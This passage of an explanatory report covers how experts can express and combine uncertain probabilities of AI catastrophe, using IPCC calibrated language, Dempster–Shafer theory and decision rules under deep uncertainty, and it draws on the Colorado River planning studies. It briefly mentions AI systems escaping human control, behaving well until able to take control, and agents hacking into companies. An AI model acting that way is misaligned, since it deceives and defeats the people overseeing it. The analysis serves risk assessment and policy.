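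The choice between averaging probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold two rival accounts of how AI will develop, and one is right, analysts should average the probabilities, just as a person unsure of the probability of a one-off event should average the possible values. If the experts all have the same evidence and differ only by random error that is as likely to halve the odds as to double them, the geometric mean of the odds cancels the error better. The first case fits the concerned and skeptical groups better, because members of each group agree with one another and still disagree with the other group after long debate.

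Each rule has a technical flaw. With simple averaging, the result depends on whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are combined. Suppose both groups accept evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. Their estimates rise to 55.6% and 0.6%, which average 28%, but applying the same evidence directly to the old average of 10.1% gives 36%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 8% either way.

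But the geometric rule's result depends on how the question is divided. Suppose the concerned group splits its 20% into 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for misuse, while the skeptics split their 0.12% into 0.01% for takeover and 0.11% for misuse. If we take geometric means for takeover, misuse and no catastrophe, and scale them to sum to 100%, the total risk is 0.85%, compared with 1.7% before the split. The ordinary average is 10.1% in both cases.

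The geometric rule also makes the pooled risk zero if a single member of the panel answers zero, whatever the others think. The median avoids this, and it did well in the tournament, but it may not reflect the views of a large minority. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 30%, the median is 1% and the average is about 10%.

Because experts have no track record of predicting catastrophes, weighting them equally is the natural default for estimating the overall probability. Hanea and Nane also prefer equal weights in Cooke's method when every expert scores very badly, since the alternative may be to give all the weight to the least wrong expert. But equal weights favor the school of thought with more members on the panel.

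## Reporting ignorance without a single probability

A panel's pooled estimate of 10% looks the same whether its members measured something or guessed. Climate scientists have tried to report the difference since 2001, when IPCC authors began labelling their findings with standard terms for uncertainty, known as calibrated language. Some AI researchers now want their own alternatives to a single probability.

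### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which the sixth assessment kept. Report authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement about it is low, medium or high. They can then combine these judgments into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Several independent lines of good evidence justify high confidence if they agree. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, report authors should say so and assign no confidence level.

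The second scale, likelihood, is for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so the word "likely" on its own implies at least high confidence. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

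Low confidence does not mean low probability. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by people who have worked on IPCC assessments, explains that a likely finding has an unlikely opposite, but scientists with low confidence in a finding need not have high confidence in its opposite. A low-confidence finding is still the best statement they can make, though later research could easily change it.

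Some statements use both scales. The IPCC reports that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2 °C (high confidence) and 5 °C (medium confidence). The meaning of medium confidence in a probability is unclear, since a degree of belief should already account for doubts about the evidence. A sensible reading is that new research is more likely to change the upper figure than the lower one.

### Problems with the terms

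The guidance warns that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome is. For example, "unlikely" may suggest a different probability for a hurricane than for a shower. Confidence terms have also changed meaning. In the guidance for the 2001 report, "very low confidence" meant a probability of 0 to 5%, but since 2010 it has not corresponded to any particular probability.

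In the fifth assessment, physical scientists mostly used the likelihood scale, researchers on the effects of climate change mostly used the confidence scale, and researchers on cutting emissions mostly used the scales for evidence and agreement. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), Janzwood's study of three later IPCC reports, notes complaints that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

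Governments, which approve the summary of each report line by line, also argue about the terms. O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022) describes the 2021 meeting at which Saudi Arabia objected to the word "dominant" because it was not calibrated language. A German delegate asked why the authors had called a finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact. Janzwood found that authors expect such disputes and may leave out findings to avoid them.

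### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The scales can also draw attention away from the tails, even though outcomes outside a "likely" range may matter most. O'Reilly recalls that the 2007 report did not assess rapid ice flow, although it noted the omission. A levee built for mid-range sea-level projections is very different from one built for the high end.

Even a correct likelihood term can be too coarse. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* gives the example of an extreme rainstorm that scientists call "extremely unlikely", which means a probability of 0 to 5%. Flood managers might respond very differently to a 1% chance and a 5% chance, but the term covers both.

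The 2010 guidance urged authors to report on the tails. In 2021 the IPCC went further and defined a category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose effects could be severe. Examples include a climate sensitivity above 5 °C and rapid loss of polar ice. For sea level, the IPCC published its usual likely range alongside a projection that included ice processes in which it had low confidence. Coastal planners could then test their plans against both.

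The category's name causes trouble because the category includes both outcomes that scientists consider improbable and outcomes whose probability they can't estimate. Climate scientists at a workshop in Paris in November 2025 thought that "low likelihood" wrongly suggested that the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it low (proceedings in the IPCC's *Progress Reports*, 2026). They proposed the name "High Impact Potential" events for events that would have severe impacts but whose probability is not well known. The IPCC has not adopted the proposal, though its next assessment will be the first with a chapter on such events.

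The proposed name would also suit an AI catastrophe better, because calling it a "low-likelihood" event would mean siding with the skeptics without giving a reason.

### The case against AI extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the premise that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So if a government wants to restrict AI because of a forecast, someone must be able to justify the forecast to people who doubt it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of doing this and reject them all.

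A forecaster could base an estimate on similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers do this with past accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

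A forecaster could instead rely on theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. That estimate is much less reliable and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

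Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

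This last argument is weaker than it looks. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and few of those questions concern rare events. Suppose instead that both forecast the same 300 independent rare events, and one gives each event a 1% chance while the other gives it a one in a million chance. If none of the events happens, the result favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1. Organisers could run such a test. The harder problem is that someone who is good at forecasting other rare events may still be bad at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

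Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, in part because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. They acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates as well, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they support forecasts of nearer events such as AI's economic effects.

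Their case against relying on a precise figure is strong, but it has weakened slightly since July 2024 because the incidents in which AI agents hacked into companies provide some data on how AI systems fail. There are still no data on how such a failure could escalate to extinction.

### Decisions imply a probability anyway

The usual reply is that a government must either act or not, and each choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities. Hopster cites the philosopher John Broome, who advises people to estimate probabilities as well as they can even when the evidence is poor.

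Suppose a $100 billion safety programme, the size Jones suggested, would cut the risk that AI kills everyone by a tenth. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the programme is worth its cost if the initial risk is above about 1 in 3,400. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no one has written down a number.

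However, the decision implies only a limit on the probability and doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. The government might reject the programme for another reason, such as doubt that it would work.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and so don't require an estimate of it. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a judgment about probabilities. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Inaction also exposes people to a risk they could reasonably refuse, so the burden of proof should not fall entirely on one side.

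### Belief and plausibility

In May 2026, Lohn proposed that experts give more than one number, using Dempster–Shafer theory, which is named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Belief and plausibility differ because a lack of evidence for something is not evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, belief in his guilt is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man. Belief in his innocence is therefore zero, which makes the plausibility of his guilt 1.

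Lohn writes each assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

Lohn's half-hidden die shows one star and two blanks, and its other three faces are hidden. For rolling a star, C is therefore 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Belief is 1/6, plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, and the probability is (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3.

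Lohn then shows how the skeptical and concerned groups could have the same belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities for it differ by a factor of 250.

| | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn does not claim that the groups actually think this. In discussions, the concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow. This suggests they disagree about the evidence on both sides.

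The example also shows a weakness in the formula for probability, which ignores I. The concerned group's 0.25 comes from evidence with a total weight of only 0.002. If N rose from 0.0015 to 0.0045, the probability would fall to 0.1. Another common convention splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It gives the skeptics a probability of 25% and the concerned group 50%, which reduces the gap from 250-fold to twofold. If a policymaker converts belief and plausibility back into a probability, the result may therefore depend more on the convention than on the evidence about AI.

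### Combining two experts

Lohn goes on to consider two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Suppose first that the rest of each assessment is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives four products:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- Only the first says catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12.
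- Only the second says catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17.

The last two products are contradictions, and their sum, 0.29, is the conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance is left, so plausibility is also 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Belief stays at 0.03, and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

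The result depends even more on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%. Lohn also tries treating all of those remainders as ignorance, and then treating each expert as only 30% reliable, which turns 70% of each assessment into ignorance.

| The rest of each assessment | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
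| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule can combine estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule in effect assumes that both started at 50%, which is an odd starting point for an unprecedented event. Both estimates then count as evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined figure is lower than either. If both experts had started at 1%, their estimates would reflect strong evidence for a catastrophe, and the ordinary rules of probability would give a combined figure of 81%.

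Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Suppose ten experts read the same articles and each assigns 15% to catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% to ignorance, either rule raises the combined belief in catastrophe to 80%. If they assign it to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule lowers the combined belief to about 1 in 34 million. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of the experts' numbers and so does not count the same articles ten times.

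### Paradoxes

The best-known paradox of Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so Dempster's rule gives it a probability of 100%. Similarly, if one expert is 99% sure that AI progress will stall, another is 99% sure that superintelligent AI will be safe, and both give catastrophe the remaining 1%, the rule gives catastrophe a probability of 100%.

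Assigning a little belief to ignorance mostly fixes this. If each doctor lowers the favoured diagnosis to 98% and assigns 1% to ignorance, the combined belief in a tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%. Experts should therefore avoid ruling anything out completely, though a result that depends so much on one percentage point is hard to trust.

Yager's rule handles Zadeh's example better, giving a belief of 0.0001 in a tumour and leaving nearly everything else as ignorance. But with three or more experts, the result can depend on the order in which the analyst combines them. Suppose two experts are certain of catastrophe and one is certain there won't be one. If the analyst starts with two who disagree, the result is complete ignorance, and adding the third expert then gives a belief in catastrophe of 1. If the analyst starts with the two who agree and then adds the dissenter, the belief in catastrophe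 is 0. Combining all three at once avoids this problem.

Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results and that none is always best. Belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and experts may estimate them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Those two questions are useful even if nobody applies Dempster's rule to the answers.

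### Probability intervals

A simpler option is to report the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. The IPCC's likelihood terms already represent such intervals, and the IPCC prefers explicit ranges such as 90–95% to these terms when there is enough information.

For the die, belief and plausibility are the lower and upper ends of the probability interval, but this may not hold when experts conflict. When two experts give probabilities of 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule produces 4.2%, which is outside the 15–20% interval. Lohn therefore warns against always reading belief and plausibility as limits on a probability.

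An interval is easy to update on new evidence. If the interval is 0.1% to 25% and new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five, it becomes 0.5% to 62.5%. But an analyst who starts from complete ignorance, with an interval of 0 to 100%, can never narrow it this way, because multiplying the odds leaves both ends unchanged. An interval also doesn't show whether the middle is more credible than the ends, and one panel member's extreme estimate can widen it greatly.

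Readers may also misjudge intervals. Hopster cites a finding by Løhre and colleagues that people see wide ranges as less certain, even though a wider range is more likely to contain the truth. Hopster also reports that the public more readily accepts statements that limit the uncertainty than statements that the range is unknown. This could tempt analysts to state limits they can't justify, which is part of why Katzav and colleagues prefer to describe possibilities.

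### One risk in six formats

The statements below all concern an AI catastrophe by 2100. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Format | Statement | What a policymaker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | The chance is 5%. | A number to use in a cost-benefit analysis, but not how good the evidence is |
| Evidence and agreement | AI could cause a catastrophe (limited evidence, low agreement). | That the experts are divided and have little to go on, but nothing about the odds |
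| Likelihood | A catastrophe is unlikely. | That the chance is at most about a third |
| High-impact event | The probability is not well known, but the impact would be severe. | That the risk deserves attention without a forecast |
| Belief and plausibility | Belief is 0.02 and plausibility is 0.70. | That there is little evidence either way |
| Interval | The chance is between 0.1% and 25%. | Which policies are worthwhile across the whole range |

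The likelihood statement is the least useful because "unlikely" covers both the concerned group's 25% and the skeptics' 0.1%, so both groups could accept it and still disagree. The IPCC's rules also would not allow it, because nobody has high confidence in the probability.

Belief and plausibility describe the state of the evidence best, but they are hard to use for decisions. A belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.70 give a probability of about 6% by Lohn's formula, but 36% if the ignorance is split equally. The interval from 0.1% to 25% is easier to use. The $100 billion programme is worthwhile anywhere in that range because it only needs a risk above 1 in 3,400. A measure that needs a risk above 5% might not be worthwhile, so the disagreement about the risk matters for that decision.

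An interval for the whole risk would be more informative if analysts also graded each link in the chain. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend grading causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. For AI, analysts might report that users can bypass current safeguards (robust evidence, high agreement), but that it is unclear whether more capable systems would try to escape human control (limited evidence, low agreement). A government could act on the first finding now and fund research into the second.

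## Choosing policy when probabilities are not agreed

A government that has to act before experts agree on the risk of an AI catastrophe can use a decision rule that needs no probabilities, or one that uses several probability estimates at once. These rules can lead to opposite policies even when applied to the same facts.

### Slow down or proceed?

Suppose slowing AI development causes a loss of 5 units whether AI is safe or dangerous, and proceeding at full speed causes no loss if AI is safe but a loss of 100 units if it is dangerous.

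Ordinary cost-benefit analysis follows the expected-value rule. If p is the probability of danger, proceeding costs 100p on average, so slowing down is cheaper when p is above 5%. Proceeding costs an average of 25 at the concerned group's estimate of 25%, and 0.1 at the skeptics' estimate of 0.1%. To choose the same policy under this rule, the two groups need to agree only on whether the risk is above 5%, and they disagree about that.

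Maximin requires no probabilities. The government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest possible loss is 5 from slowing down and 100 from proceeding, so the government slows down.

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the option that would have been best in the state that turned out to be true. If the government slows down, its regret is 5 if AI is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. If it proceeds, its regret is 0 if AI is safe and 95 if it is dangerous. The rule therefore again picks slowing down, with a maximum regret of 5 rather than 95.

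Maximin and minimax regret give different answers if slowing down might not work. Suppose AI could be so dangerous that the catastrophe happens whether we slow down or proceed. The loss would then be 105 if we slow down and 100 if we proceed, so maximin favours proceeding. Minimax regret still favours slowing down, because the regret from slowing down in vain is only 5. Maximin in effect rejects any safety measure that involves some loss and might fail, which is a good reason not to use it for catastrophes.

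A fourth approach is to treat the cost of slowing down as an insurance premium. The government decides the most it would pay to make the worst outcomes less likely or less severe, and pays if the danger is plausible and the price is below that limit. The comparison is loose because insurance compensates people after a loss, which would be impossible if civilization ended, so the spending is more like fitting sprinklers than buying fire insurance.

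### Precaution can point both ways

In a third possible state, AI is safe and would have averted some other disaster, such as a pandemic. Slowing down results in a loss of 100 in this state, because the disaster happens.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | AI would avert another disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of slowing down | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Cost of proceeding | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Regret from slowing down | 5 | 0 | 100 |
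| Regret from proceeding | 0 | 95 | 0 |

The maximum regret is now 100 for slowing down and 95 for proceeding, so minimax regret favours proceeding. Maximin gives a tie. If the loss from the other disaster were 94 instead of 100, minimax regret would still favour slowing down. With a loss of 100, the third state reverses the choice even if its probability is one in a billion, because minimax regret does not use probabilities.

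This is a version of Bailey's objection to the dismal theorem, that catastrophes can follow from precautions too.

Probabilities make the objection easier to assess. If the third state has probability q, slowing down costs 5 + 95q on average and is cheaper than proceeding when

p > 5% + 0.95q.

If the other disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a one-year delay makes q about 0.1% and raises the break-even risk from 5% to 5.1%. A ten-year delay raises it to about 6%. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 25%, q would have to be above 21% to justify proceeding. Precaution can therefore support either delaying or proceeding, but the two cases are usually not equally strong.

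### The case for climate insurance

Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, defends Weitzman's view that climate policy should be treated as insurance against catastrophe. Frank starts from the premise that economists who advise governments should be honest about what they don't know and consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Philosophers call the risk of harm from such mistakes "inductive risk".

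When the evidence is compatible with both a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed estimate of climate damage, an economist could wrongly use either one. Wrongly using the fat tail may make the carbon tax too high, which is a fairly predictable and manageable cost, while wrongly using the thin tail could lead to a catastrophe. Frank concludes that economists may therefore have a duty to include the fat tail.

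Including fat-tailed uncertainty can greatly raise the social cost of carbon. Frank cites a 2011 study by Simon Dietz, who did this in a climate-economy model called PAGE and capped the largest possible loss at 99% of consumption. With greenhouse gases stabilised at 550 parts per million, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide did an average of $224 or $378 of damage, depending on how Dietz discounted the future. The 5–95% range around the $378 figure was $27 to $1,741. The US government's estimate from the same model was about $43, though it used higher discount rates.

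The insurance argument requires someone to set the maximum premium, which brings back Weitzman's problem of putting a value on a whole civilization. It is unclear, for example, whether that value is just the value of everyone's life added together. The argument also focuses on the survival of civilization, which leaves out questions of justice, such as who should pay for emissions cuts and who suffers most from moderate warming.

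Frank thinks the argument's weakest point is that it treats estimates as either permissible or not, when evidence can support one estimate somewhat better than another. If the thin-tailed estimate were much better supported, the harm from a mistake would not be enough to justify using the fat-tailed one.

Frank also considers whether precaution could count against cutting emissions. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that it does not, because there is no scientifically plausible way for emissions cuts to cause a catastrophe. A carbon tax might be too high or hurt the poor, but it would not end civilization.

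Steel's answer is less convincing for AI, because strict controls on AI could plausibly contribute to a disaster. Someone who wants to slow AI down therefore has to argue that the risk from controls is smaller than the risk from AI itself.

### Robust decision making

During the Falklands War in 1982, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, challenged their colleagues to predict the fighting with RAND's combat simulations. The colleagues declined, saying the simulations were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight such models could offer if nobody trusted their predictions.

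Researchers at RAND later developed robust decision making (RDM), one method for choosing policy when probabilities are not agreed. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts run a model thousands of times under different assumptions to find when a plan would fail, then try to improve the plan. A robust plan performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

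One of its largest applications was a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the main dams, carried out the study with seven US states and help from RAND. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year among those states (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million. The Bureau says that scientists expect the river to become drier but have no agreed way to assign probabilities to its future flows.

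The analysts combined possible river flows with six projections of water demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate. They took the flows from historical records, ancient climates and climate models. The combinations produced 23,508 futures, and the analysts did not assign probabilities to them.

The first candidate policy was existing management. A computer model simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060 and recorded whether each future met targets such as keeping Lake Mead's surface above 1,000 feet.

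Software then searched the results for simple conditions that separated the failures from the successes. The lower part of the basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Conditions like these had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take them seriously without agreeing on their probability.

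**Revision.** The analysts combined measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation into packages. In their simulations, a manager started the next measure whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a trigger, rather than on a fixed timetable. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more emphasis on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit reports that aggressive measures could reduce the basin's vulnerabilities by perhaps half.

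A 2015 follow-up study by Bloom measured regret as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping existing management led to high regret in dry futures, while carrying out every measure regardless of conditions led to high regret in wet ones. Plans with triggers were more balanced, but no single set of triggers was best in every future. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, even the full list of measures would probably be inadequate. The analysis used probabilities only at the end, when people could see which disagreements about them affected the decision.

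The river has since become a hard test of the approach. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the two main reservoirs, fell to record lows in August 2026. The states had failed to agree on new long-term rules, so the federal government adopted a ten-year framework for issuing operating rules, normally for two years at a time. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) calls the previous rules "not robust enough" and warns that in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs.

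The 2012 study identified the danger well in advance, but it did not lead seven states to agree on who should give up water. Its successor, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), describes how the agency tested its new options across a broad range of flows. Aspen Journalism reports that some experts think the agency's flow estimates don't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. A plan that performs well across thousands of simulated futures can still fail if the river turns out to be drier than in any of them.

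### Learning when mistakes are hard to undo

Triggers work only if people learn about a problem while they can still act on it. Climate policy partly meets this condition. The planet warms over decades, so governments can raise or lower a carbon tax as evidence comes in. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a government that waits for proof before cutting emissions can no longer avoid some of the damage. Money spent on emissions cuts that prove unnecessary can't be recovered either, but that loss has a limit.

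Learning can be slow even with good measurements. Bloom simulated a planner who in 2012 gives a 50% chance to declining supply on the Colorado River, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to everything else. In the simulation, the severe decline occurs. By 2040, the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still isn't certain which kind of decline is under way. Water managers can cope with this because they can add supply in stages. In Bloom's illustrative plan, they would find 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030 and more than 3.6 million during the following decade if conditions got worse.

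Governments have much less time to respond to AI. If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, the UN panel's figure, a government that took a year to respond to a warning would face systems able to complete tasks three to eight times as long as when the warning came.

The earlier example can show how good the warnings need to be. Suppose a government can proceed while monitoring AI closely, at a cost of 1. If AI is dangerous, a warning comes in time with probability w, and the government slows down at a further cost of 5. Otherwise the catastrophe happens. If there are no false alarms, this policy costs an average of

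1 + p × (100 − 95w).

The table leaves out the third state and shows when monitoring is cheaper than both slowing down now and proceeding without monitoring.

| Chance that a warning comes in time | Monitoring is the cheapest option if the probability of danger is |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% to 28% |
| 50% | 2.1% to 7.6% |
| 20% | Never |

If warnings are reliable, people who put the danger at 2% and people who put it at 25% could support the same policy. But if half the warnings fail, those who put it at 25% should want to slow down immediately.

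Monitoring also helps if AI might avert another disaster. In that state it costs only 1, because the government never slows down. If AI is dangerous and warnings are 90% reliable, the average regret is 10.5, far below the maximum of 95 for proceeding and 100 for slowing down. Finding a better option therefore does more good here than arguing about the rule. (A strict user of minimax regret would treat a missed warning as a separate state with a regret of 96, and would proceed without monitoring to save one unit.)

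The value of w for AI is unclear. The incidents in which agents hacked into companies show that some dangerous behaviour is visible before a catastrophe, but a system that behaved well until it could take control would give no warning. Even a clear warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Anthropic asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cover at most a quarter of a year-long government response, so governments would need to do much of the preparation beforehand.

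Some AI developers have made "if-then commitments", which specify in advance what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Developers then don't need to predict when that will happen, but someone still has to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer has to keep its promise when rivals are catching up. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' published thresholds differ and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

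### Preparing for AI crises without ranking them

Mengesha and colleagues used the principles of RDM to identify the capabilities governments would need in an AI crisis. They argue that planning for the most probable scenario often fails. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

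They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three features, including whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. This gave them 28 scenarios. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system.

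For each scenario, the team asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, it would favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm. Under an insurance rule, it would count only those that are irreplaceable in the worst scenarios.

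So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are mainly a demonstration. Under most rules, the top priorities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study confirms this, governments could start on those before agreeing on the risk or the rule. Some agreement is expected, however, because the rules share several criteria and all use the same people's ratings. Under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed systems came first with 32%.

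The team judged that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities in time for most scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were also irreplaceable, so a government that had prepared most of them might still fail. Monitoring is therefore less useful without preparation, because a government that starts preparing only after a warning may be too late.

Even without probabilities, the method can weight dangers unequally, because counting each scenario once gives more influence to whichever danger has the most scenarios. When the US government used 15 scenarios to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. Mengesha and colleagues try to make the choice of scenarios visible by selecting them according to stated features. Their method does not specify when a government should act, so it would still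 need triggers.

Governments can use probabilities for some decisions without using them for all. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. It recommends the same combination for AI, but today's systems are too opaque to support strong guarantees, so it calls for research into AI whose safety developers can prove.
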